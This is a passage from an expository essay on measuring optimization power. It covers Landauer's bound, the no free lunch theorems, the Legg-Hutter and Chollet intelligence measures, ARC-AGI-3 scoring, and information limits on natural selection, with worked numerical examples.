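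Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit using 78% of the energy supposedly required by the Landauer bound. A feedback circuit created the two wells of their memory by switching the force on a cantilever when it crossed the midpoint. Delaying the switch until slightly after the midpoint drew energy out of the cantilever at each crossing and cooled it, so erasure took less energy. But to time the switch, the circuit had to store which side the cantilever had come from. Dago and Bellon conclude that the circuit was acting as a Maxwell's demon, and that the bound still holds once one accounts for its memory.

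### Memory that doesn't help prediction

Even a memory that nobody erases can waste energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a system in state s that responds to a changing signal x. Its memory is what its state reveals about the present signal, and its predictive power is what the same state reveals about the next one:

I_mem = I(s_t; x_t), I_pred = I(s_t; x_{t+1})

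On average, the work lost each time the signal changes is

W_lost = kT (I_mem − I_pred)

with the information in nats. Suppose the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and flips with probability 1/4 at each step, while the system always holds an exact copy of its present value. The copy contains 1 bit about the present signal but only 0.19 bits about the next. The other 0.81 bits cost 0.56 kT per step. If the signal never changed, the copy would cost nothing, and if every value were independent of the last, the entire bit would be wasted.

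Still and colleagues add these losses to Landauer's bound and conclude that a system with a memory must be predictive to be as energy-efficient as possible. A system without memory satisfies the equation trivially, so the result doesn't explain why anything should have a memory. The equation also treats only information about the next step as useful, so a fact that will become useful in ten steps but not in the next one counts as waste for now. More importantly for optimization, Still and colleagues assume that the system doesn't influence the signal, which leaves out thermostats, animals and anything else that acts on what it senses. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out a further assumption, that the system's free energy falls as it settles after each change.

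### Chips, brains and speed

Ordinary computers use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. The energies in this table come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The last column shows each energy divided by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 K.

| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
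| 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Accessing a bit in main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

In principle, moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, but in real chips it takes more energy than arithmetic because the chip has to charge its wires. Heat would constantly flip a switch that worked at Landauer's bound, so Ho and colleagues expect practical switches to need at least ten to a hundred times that energy. They estimate that chips of the present kind could at best perform 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as many as the chips of 2023. Each operation would still use 74,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. They intend the estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it excludes reversible designs.

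*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a very different figure for the brain, putting its power for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times the theoretical minimum. But that minimum assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, a number from the paper's own model of the brain, and 128 erased bits per operation, as if neurons worked with 64-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of the brain's precision closer to 4 bits. Using 4-bit numbers in the same calculation raises the ratio to about 20, and also assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second raises it to over 100,000. The true ratio is unknown until someone can define what counts as an operation in a brain.

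Energy also limits how fast a system can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most 4E/h fully distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. For one joule, that is 6 × 10³³ states per second. The system must contain this energy but need not turn it into heat. Computers reach other limits much sooner. Ho and colleagues note that light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a fast computer can't be very spread out.

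### Why joules don't convert into bits of preference

The minimum energy needed to set a switch whose position is unknown does not depend on how much the switch affects. The 100 characters of code that start a superintelligent AI contain 600 bits, and erasing that many bits takes as little as 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Conversely, the AI that uses the energy output of a star to stop one coin from landing heads scores only one bit on Yudkowsky's measure.

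In a special case, the score corresponds to the minimum heat released. If a memory contains N random bits and someone wants them all to be 0, resetting it scores N bits and releases at least N kT ln 2 of heat. This correspondence fails when the preferred outcome is not more orderly than the default. Suppose a closed valve keeps a gas in one half of a box and has a one in a million chance of failing. Someone who wants the gas to fill the box can open the valve and score about 20 bits, even though the entropy of the gas rises and a piston could extract work as it expands.

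The bound is also not much use as an upper limit. A kilowatt-hour is enough to erase about 10²⁷ bits at 300 K, whereas the short delivery route from the earlier example scored 16.6 bits.

These cases are a problem for attempts to treat cognition as a kind of thermodynamic work. Daniel C equates the capacity to do work with the capacity to optimize. That fits a demon sorting gas molecules, whose free memory limits how much entropy it can remove, but opening the valve requires no such capacity. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) combines the result of Still and colleagues with the idea that, other things being equal, externally driven matter tends towards states whose histories reliably dissipated work. The two ideas seem to conflict, since one concerns wasting little energy and the other concerns a tendency towards states reached by dissipating it.

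Still and colleagues suggest that natural selection favors energy efficiency and therefore prediction. This is plausible for molecular machines, some of which are close to 100% efficient. One molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, supplies about 20 kT, so a loss of 0.56 kT per step could matter. Energy efficiency is a much weaker reason for prediction in a computer chip, because sending one bit across the chip already takes over a hundred million kT. Efficiency also has no bearing on what the predictions are used for. Two chess programs that differ only in a minus sign, so that one plays to win and the other to lose, can do the same calculations and release the same heat.

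## Optimizing across many problems: intelligence measures and the no free lunch theorems

An optimizer uses time, memory and money as well as energy. A high score on a single problem may mean only that the optimizer used a lot of these resources. For example, a program that tests every order of ten delivery stops is certain to find the shortest route, so a cleverer program can't beat its score.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asking what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. One reader answered that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, because someone who buys a phone is paying for the work of its engineers. That may explain where the bits came from, but they still don't measure the buyer's own ability. Another reader suggested separating power, which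 is an optimizer's effect on the world, from effort, which is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources each round uses. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's longer reply to Hanson, compares two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. If the digits must all be the same, only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. If they must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song, many more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though a few lines of code are enough for the first task and not for the second.

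Yudkowsky answered that identical digits seem easy only because we think of the short program without noticing any effort. He argued that if someone had to submit random outputs to a black box that answers "good" or "bad", a song would be easier to find than identical digits. The reply was that identical digits become easy again if the box grades outputs on a scale, since one can change the digits one at a time and keep the improvements. Both points seem right. Difficulty depends on the search method and the feedback it gets, and the formula includes neither.

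### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an optimizer to use few resources and to succeed in many kinds of situations. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess but could have done nothing if he had kicked the computer off the table.

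*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* concedes that Yudkowsky's first suggestion, dividing bits by resources, is naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but 80-bit solutions are about a trillion (2^40) times rarer than 40-bit solutions, and the second mind needed only twice as many operations to find one. If testing a random guess took one operation, a trillion guesses would typically reach about 40 bits, so the first mind would do no better than random guessing.

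One could instead subtract the bits that random guessing would reach with the same resources. That leaves the first mind with about 0 bits and the second with about 39. It also removes the advantage of exhaustive search, but it requires deciding how many operations a guess should count as.

Efficiency also involves more than one resource. If one program finds a solution in an hour using 10 gigabytes of memory and another finds it in two hours using one, we can't say which is more efficient without deciding how much memory an hour is worth. Hanson recommended what economists call a production function, which describes how output on a task varies with each input. Market prices could then make the inputs comparable. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the problem to whoever sets the prices, and that a society with stupid hedge funds would value resources badly. He thought he might have to settle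 for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources and many pairs remain unranked.

It is also unclear whose resources to count. Deep Blue's programmers designed it once, while the computer has to work out its moves again in every game. Suppose the design took 1,000 units of some resource and each game takes 1. The average is 1,001 units per game if Deep Blue plays once, but only 2 if it plays 1,000 games. The program is the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't reflect how well it plays. But if we ignore the resources used in design, a program that looks up answers somebody else has worked out will seem extremely efficient.

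In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes defining optimization power as bits per unit of time, which avoids some of these questions by counting only time as a resource. If a system gains 3 bits in three hours, its average power is 1 bit per hour. Altair also wants to look at the whole curve of optimization over time, because systems with the same average can behave very differently. One might improve exponentially, another might get worse before it gets better, and a third might achieve almost nothing until a sudden rise at the end. Altair suggests that an early decline could indicate an agent that accepts worse states now to reach better ones later. However, the measure doesn't separate a good method from a fast computer, since running the same program twice as fast doubles its power.

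### The no free lunch theorem

Measuring ability across domains also requires some way to average over problems. The simplest is to weight every possible problem equally. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved that no search algorithm is better than any other by this standard.

They consider a finite set X of options and a finite set Y of values. A problem is a function f that assigns a value to every option, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. An algorithm evaluates one option, uses the result to choose another, and continues without evaluating any option twice. Let v_a(f, m) be the first m values that algorithm a finds on problem f, and let c be any measure of performance that depends only on those values, such as the highest one. Then for any two algorithms a and b and any score k,

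(number of problems f with c(v_a(f, m)) = k) = (number of problems f with c(v_b(f, m)) = k)

One can check this by hand with two options, x₁ and x₂, and two values, 0 and 1. Algorithm a starts with x₁ and algorithm b with x₂.

| Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ | Values found by a, in order | Values found by b, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
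| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

After one evaluation, each algorithm has found a 1 in two of the four problems. After two, each has produced all four possible sequences exactly once.

The general proof relies on the same symmetry. Across all the problems that fit the values an algorithm has already seen, any untried option takes each value equally often, so it doesn't matter which option the algorithm tries next. Every sequence of m values therefore comes from exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) problems, whichever algorithm is running. If the aim is to find a maximum, an algorithm that always moves uphill does only as well on average as one that always moves downhill or one that searches at random.

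Wolpert and Macready count only evaluations of different options and ignore running time. If repeated evaluations also counted, algorithms would perform differently even in the smallest example. An algorithm that evaluates x₁ twice finds a 1 in two of the four problems, while one that evaluates both options finds it in three. Many practical algorithms repeat evaluations, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this takes them outside the theorem's conditions.

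Two algorithms with the same average performance also aren't interchangeable. Wolpert and Macready point out that one could beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many. Someone who mainly wants to avoid very poor results could have a good reason to prefer one of them.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of problems. If all problems in the set are equally likely, it holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which option has which value in any of its problems gives a problem that is also in the set. With two options, the problems (0, 1) and (1, 0) form such a set. The problems (0, 0) and (0, 1) do not, because swapping the options in (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which is missing. On this second set, an algorithm that starts with x₂ finds a 1 on its first try half the time, while one that starts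 with x₁ never does.

Suppose the outcomes X0 to X7 are behind eight doors in an unknown order. The set of 40,320 possible orders is closed under permutation, so all algorithms that open the same number of doors, without repeats, and keep the best outcome have the same average score on Yudkowsky's measure. That average is 1.09 bits for one door, 2.34 for four and 3 for all eight.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the average time such searches take. If n of the |X| options are optimal, any algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average to find one of them. With 1,000 options, that is 500.5 evaluations if one is optimal and 100.1 if nine are.

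Few sets of problems meet the condition. The number of non-empty sets that do is

2^C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|) − 1

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The total number of non-empty sets is 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1.

| Options | Values | Sets closed under permutation | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 8 | 2 | 511 | about 10^77 |

The rare sets could be the ones we meet in practice, so this count alone doesn't show that the theorem is irrelevant. Igel and Toussaint answer that options in real problems usually have neighbours. Suppose an oven has ten temperature settings, and the quality of the bread, on a scale from 0 to 10, never changes by more than 2 points between neighbouring settings. Shuffling the settings could put the best bread next to the worst, which breaks this rule, so the set of functions that obey it is not closed under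 permutation. A limit on the number of local optima has the same effect if it is below the possible maximum.

If some problems are more likely than others, the no free lunch theorem holds only when any two problems with the same values in a different order are equally likely. Igel and Toussaint note that a probability distribution chosen at random has no chance of meeting this condition exactly. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that similar results hold only in a few extreme cases.

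When the condition fails, some algorithm must be better than another by some measure of performance, but perhaps only slightly. Igel and Toussaint call this advantage a "free appetizer". Wolpert and Macready had already accepted that no practitioner faces all possible problems equally often. They argue that this isn't enough to justify a particular algorithm, because someone has to know the problems' structure and choose an algorithm that fits it. If one averages over all possible probability distributions of problems, instead of over all problems, every algorithm again does equally well.

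### Whether general intelligence is possible

Some people have concluded from the theorem that general intelligence is impossible. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. If no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, then an algorithm can be intelligent only with respect to some of them. Yudkowsky agrees that no mind could optimize in every possible universe, but adds that most of those universes would be at maximum entropy.

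Nearly all possible problems are random noise. There are 2^n ways to assign values of 0 or 1 to n options, but fewer than 2^(n − 20) programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than a plain list of the values. So fewer than one problem in a million has enough pattern for such a program to produce its values. An average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over problems with nothing to learn.

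Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, reject weighting all problems equally. If all possible histories of the sky's colour were equally likely, we could not use a thousand years of blue skies to predict tomorrow's. They give simpler problems more weight, using Solomonoff's prior, which assigns a probability of roughly 2^−K to a problem whose shortest program is K bits long. This prior favours problems with some pattern without specifying which pattern. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a similar argument, and adds that the no free lunch theorems would make general intelligence "essentially futile", which contradicts our experience.

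Lattimore and Hutter study classification, where an algorithm sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. They prove that with a simplicity prior, some algorithm does better than chance, but call this result "extremely weak". How well an algorithm does also depends on which examples it sees. Take the 16 binary strings from 0000 to 1111, labelled by their first digit. If an algorithm is given only the labels of the first eight, they are all 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all the remaining strings. Randomly chosen examples would probably reveal the true rule.

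Optimization is harder than classification because the algorithm chooses which options to look at and has to balance learning about the problem against trying the option that seems best. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that a simplicity prior makes some search algorithms better than others. But the improvement is limited, because a problem can be simple to describe and hard to solve.

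Their example is a needle in a haystack, where one of N options has value 1 and all the others have value 0. Describing such a problem takes about log₂ N bits for the needle's position plus a fixed number for the general pattern. Each needle problem therefore has a probability of about c/N, for some constant c. There are N of them, so together they have a probability of about c however large N is. Any algorithm needs (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average to find a needle, so its average over all problems is at least about

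c(N + 1)/2

The search time therefore grows in proportion to the number of options, even for an ideal algorithm that no computer could run. Everitt and colleagues caution against interpreting this too pessimistically, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny and one algorithm may still be much faster than another. They conclude that simplicity doesn't fully explain what makes a problem easy to optimize and that some other criterion is needed.

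In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have biases that suit it. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated domains, and language models preferred simple sequences even before training.

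These replies seem to rebut the claim that general intelligence is impossible, since nobody needs to solve patternless problems. But they work better for prediction than for search, and they make generality depend on which problems a system will meet, which the theorem does not settle.

### Active information

William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the no free lunch theorems to argue that evolution cannot succeed without help from an intelligence. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, published in 2009, Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks measured this help. If a random search finds a target with probability p and the actual search finds it with probability q, the search's active information is

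log₂(q/p)

A single random guess at a 28-character sentence, written in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, is right with probability 27^−28, which corresponds to 133 bits. Suppose a program makes random changes to a string, keeps whichever version is closest to the sentence, and practically always succeeds within 4,000 guesses. Random search with 4,000 guesses succeeds with a probability of about 2^−121, so the program's active information is about 121 bits.

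Active information equals Yudkowsky's score, −log₂ p, when the search is certain to succeed and the target contains every outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The two measures differ when success is uncertain. The gambler who bet at random on one of eight numbers and won scores 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure but zero bits of active information, because the bet was no more likely to win than any other random bet.

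Dembski and Marks's argument about where active information comes from is controversial. Suppose we pick a search at random from a pool whose average probability of success is p. At most a fraction p/q of the searches can succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise the average would exceed p. The chance of picking one of these is therefore at most p/q, which corresponds to at least log₂(q/p) bits, as much active information as a search with success probability q provides. Dembski and Marks infer that searching for a better search gains nothing overall, and that the information must ultimately come from an intelligent source.

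The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the searches found in nature come from a pool that does no better than chance on average. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized this kind of assumption in 2007. If all ways of assigning fitness to DNA sequences were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as harmful, on average, as replacing all of it with random letters. Real organisms usually survive single-letter changes. Joe Felsenstein and Tom English made a related objection to active information in 2015. They argued that under ordinary physics, similar organisms tend to have similar fitness, which together with reproduction makes evolution much better than random search. According to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch theorem*, Wolpert described Dembski's earlier treatment of the theorems as "written in jello".

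Active information can still measure how well a search suits a problem, relative to a stated baseline, but it doesn't show whether a designer, a physical law or an earlier process of selection produced the match.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

If a uniform average makes all algorithms equal, a measure of intelligence has to weight some problems more heavily than others. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that uses simplicity for this purpose. Their informal definition, which Yudkowsky counts among those closest to his own, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

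Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each additional bit of program length halves the environment's weight.

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, which is the idealized computer that runs it. Suppose environment A takes 3 bits to describe on one machine and environment B takes 6. An agent that gets full reward in A and none in B then scores 1/8, while an agent with the opposite abilities scores 1/64. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too. Lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant, but this bound doesn't help much, because a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a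 factor of about a million.

In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, even one that always takes the same action, one can choose a reference machine that puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. One can rule out such machines as unnatural, but there is no generally accepted definition of a natural one.

The formula also doesn't account for computing resources. An agent that searches exhaustively before every action gets the same score as one that finds the same actions immediately. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, which gets the highest possible score, requires calculations that no computer could complete.

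### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, from 2019, counts resources, but of a different kind. It argues that skill alone isn't evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge of a task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. This is Hanson's point about wealth applied to machines. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the measure is

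average over tasks of [value of the task × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't provide. The full formula defines all three in terms of program lengths, and it averages over possible courses of training.

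Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard. For both, the task has a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has most of the solution built in, with priors of 0.9 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.6/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Counting built-in knowledge as priors is one way to account for the work that went into designing Deep Blue, since its programmers' knowledge of chess would count as priors.

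Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet leaves out computing time and energy, though he accepts that they could be included. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet chooses tasks within the range of human abilities and doesn't claim that the result would be universal, which is consistent with his view of the no free lunch theorem.

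### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC tests are a practical attempt to measure this kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. The games are meant to require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so that neither people nor machines can rely on having learned similar tasks.

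The score depends on how many actions a system takes to complete a level, compared with people who are playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The formula caps the credit for beating the human figure. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 30 scores 11%. Trying everything therefore sharply lowers the score, even if it eventually works. But the formula counts only actions in the game, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

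A system could score about 70% on ARC-AGI-3 either by completing every level with 19% more actions than people need, or by matching people on levels worth 70% of the total and failing the rest. Adapting the test set-up to a particular model raises the same question as Deep Blue's design. If the set-up counts as part of the system, the score measures the model and the set-up together. If we want to measure the model alone, the work of adapting the set-up should count against the model's score, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include it.

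## Natural selection as an optimizer

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, although no part of the process represents a goal. It is therefore not an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal search guided by an explicit objective. It can still be one under definitions that require only that a state move up an ordering. Here the state is the mix of types in a population, and states are usually ordered by average fitness, where an individual's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring.

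### Fisher's theorem and its limits

If type i makes up a share pᵢ of an asexual population and has fitness wᵢ, its share in the next generation is

pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness. If each type's fitness stays constant, the average rises by

w̄′ − w̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the variance 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.009. It can never fall, because a variance is never negative.

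R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection covers organisms that reproduce sexually. *On the accessibility of adaptive phenotypes of a bacterial metabolic network* (2009) describes the theorem as saying that, in a fixed environment, fitness rises in proportion to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Additive variance is the part that comes from adding up the average effects of separate genes. Other variance may not raise fitness, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. For example, individuals with two different versions of a gene might have a fitness of 1, while those with two copies of the same version have a fitness of 0.8. If both versions are equally common, fitness varies between individuals but its average doesn't rise.

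The theorem doesn't imply that fitness will keep rising. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, and *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011) notes that fitness soon levels off without new mutations.

Nor does it imply that a population ends up better off, because each individual's environment includes the others. Suppose each tree in a wood of short trees produces 100 seeds, while a taller tree that shades its neighbours produces 120. Once every tree is tall, each produces only 80, because they all use more energy growing their trunks and none gets extra light. A short tree among them would produce only 60, so being tall is still an advantage even though the average has fallen from 100 to 80. This is compatible with Fisher's theorem, which treats each type's fitness as fixed at its present value and so leaves out the harm that tall trees do to one another.

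In the wood, selection at least moves up an ordering by height, but sometimes there is no ordering for it to move up. Suppose type A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A. A population of mostly B then turns into mostly A, then mostly C, then mostly B again. These replacements can't all be steps up an ordering, because the population ends up back where it started. Yudkowsky accepts that one can't interpret a process as optimizing while it goes round such a cycle.

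### One bit per generation

Fisher's variance has a counterpart in information theory. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, puts fitness on a logarithmic scale and measures the information gained by selection as the sum of two KL divergences, from the old mix of types to the new and from the new to the old. In the example with fitnesses of 1 and 1.2, this sum is about 0.012 bits per generation.

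The fraction of offspring that survive limits how many bits selection can supply per generation. Suppose every individual in an asexual population has two offspring, and half of all offspring die before reproducing. Even if all the deaths occur among other types, a type can at most double its share each generation. A type that starts as one individual in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over. Its takeover is worth 10 bits, because a random member of the original population had a 2^−10 chance of being that type, so selection supplies at most 1 bit per generation. If two parents have 16 offspring and only two survive, the limit is 3 bits.

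In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that specifying which half of a population dies takes far more than one bit. For 1,000 individuals, it takes about 995 bits. Yudkowsky replied that an observer could read that much information from deliberately chosen deaths, but that it doesn't end up in gene frequencies.

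In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated the rate at which natural selection accumulates genetic information. He ignored chance and assumed that replacing one version of a gene with another uses up part of a population's capacity to reproduce. He took this reduction to be 0.199 per generation and divided it by ln 2 to get 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, at most about 100 million bits would have accumulated since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. The physicist David MacKay later credited Kimura with a maximum of 1 bit per generation, assuming that the population doubles each generation.

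Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a similar limit that he first published in 1995. It concerns information in the observable traits of a species, not in its DNA. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue eyes, the species has gained 1 bit. It also gains 1 bit if the standard deviation of its members' weights falls from 10 kilograms to 5. With an average of N offspring per pair, the long-run gain is less than about

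log₂(N/2) bits per generation

for all traits together. Short bursts can be faster. For example, if moles had lost their eyes through a single genetic switch but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

Worden concludes that the human brain contains little new design information compared with what was already in the mammalian brain. At less than 1 bit per generation and 20 years per generation, two million years would add less than 100,000 bits. He says the limit also holds for sexual reproduction, but concedes that his argument for it is not a rigorous proof.

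### What sex adds

MacKay reached a very different result in 1999, using a model that Worden describes and criticizes. In the model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives to reproduce.

In a random starting population, the number of good positions has an average of G/2 and a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the upper half of a bell curve raises its average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the gain is

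0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G

For G = 10^8, that is 4,000 more good positions in one generation. Without sex, selection soon leaves only copies of a few good genomes, and further progress requires new mutations, so MacKay's population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, each child combines parts of two genomes. This restores much of the variation, so the next round of selection can again achieve a gain of order √G.

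However, a genome can have more good positions than bits of information about its environment. A random genome has G/2 good positions and no information about its environment. One commenter on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* compared this to a true-or-false exam. Suppose the exam has 100 questions with random answers, and a friend tells a student who knows nothing whether "true" or "false" is correct more often. By giving that answer every time, the student uses this one bit to raise the average score from 50 to about 54.

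The same reasoning applies to MacKay's model. If a position is good with probability ½ + δ instead of ½, its KL divergence from a random position is about 2δ²/ln 2 bits. After one generation, δ is 0.4/√G, and the total over all G positions is 0.46 bits, however long the genome is. But the divergence grows with the square of δ, so later generations gain much more. A genome with only good positions contains G bits, and a large population gets close to this in a number of generations proportional to √G. The average rate is therefore of order √G bits per generation, so sex does break the one-bit limit in this model.

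Worden mainly objects that fitness is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme works, so he compares fitness to a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This is a good objection where parts are useless on their own. But multiplicative fitness does not by itself undermine MacKay's argument. If each good position multiplies fitness by 1.01, individuals rank in the same order as if each added one point, and only the ranking determines which half survives.

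### The bound on genome complexity

Selection also has to preserve the information it has accumulated, because copying errors keep damaging it. In 2007, Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to calculate how much information a mammal's genome could hold. A harmful mutation persists until its carriers fail to reproduce. One that kills only one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death, so mild and severe mutations lead to equally many deaths ("one mutation, one death"). With 10^−8 errors per base (one letter of DNA) per generation, one bit of selection could protect about 10^8 bases. At 2 bits per base, this is 25 megabytes, or a thirtieth of the human genome.

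Yudkowsky then simulated a sexual population, and the results didn't match his prediction. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the number of positions selection can maintain grows as 1/m², not 1/m, where m is the error rate. With 1,000 positions and m = 0.005, about 947 stayed good, whereas Yudkowsky's reasoning implied a maximum of 200.

One death can remove several harmful mutations, and the mistake was to assume that it removes only one. Suppose individuals have 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the half with the most mutations die, the survivors have about 92 on average. There is one death for each survivor, and each survivor has on average about eight fewer mutations than the original population.

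For m = 10^−8, 1/m² is 10^16, far more than the number of bases in the human genome. But the simulation assumed that mating is random and that exactly the least fit half dies, which makes selection more efficient than it really is. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought evolution is slow, since nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation. The failure of the bound doesn't show that the rest of the human genome is useful.

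### The smallest advantage that matters

In these simple models, fitter individuals always leave more offspring. In reality, an animal with a better gene may die in a storm before it reproduces. Biologists call the resulting random changes in gene frequencies genetic drift.

Suppose a new version of a gene gives its carriers a fitness of 1 + s, compared with 1 for everyone else, in an asexual population of constant size N. When its share is p, selection raises the share by about s·p(1 − p) per generation, while drift randomly changes it by about √(p(1 − p)/N). Drift alone takes on the order of N generations to eliminate one of two common versions, so selection has only about that long to act and makes little difference unless Ns is around 1 or more.

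A standard approximation for the probability that a single new copy eventually takes over is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Without any advantage, the probability is 1/N. For N = 10,000:

| Advantage s | Ns | Chance of taking over | Compared with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.98% | 198 times as high |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.023% | 2.3 times as high |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0101% | 1.01 times as high |

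In a population of a million, a mutation with a fitness advantage of 0.0001 would be about 200 times as likely to take over as one with no effect on fitness, so larger populations can respond to smaller advantages. In a small population, a slightly harmful mutation can spread almost as if it were harmless.

### Accumulating information and keeping it

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define information as the KL divergence between the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes with and without selection. Their definition includes drift. If selection fixes n positions in the DNA that would otherwise be random, the genome contains 2n bits of information. The information in a trait can't exceed that in the genotype, which can't exceed that in the frequencies of all genotypes in the population.

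They prove that the last of these quantities increases by at most kN·C bits per generation, on average, where

C = Σ x_g ŵ_g log₂ ŵ_g

Here x_g is the share of genotype g, and ŵ_g is its fitness divided by the population's average. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population has a relative fitness of 2 and the other half 0, C is 1 bit. The earlier limits roughly correspond to C, so the new bound is higher by a factor of kN.

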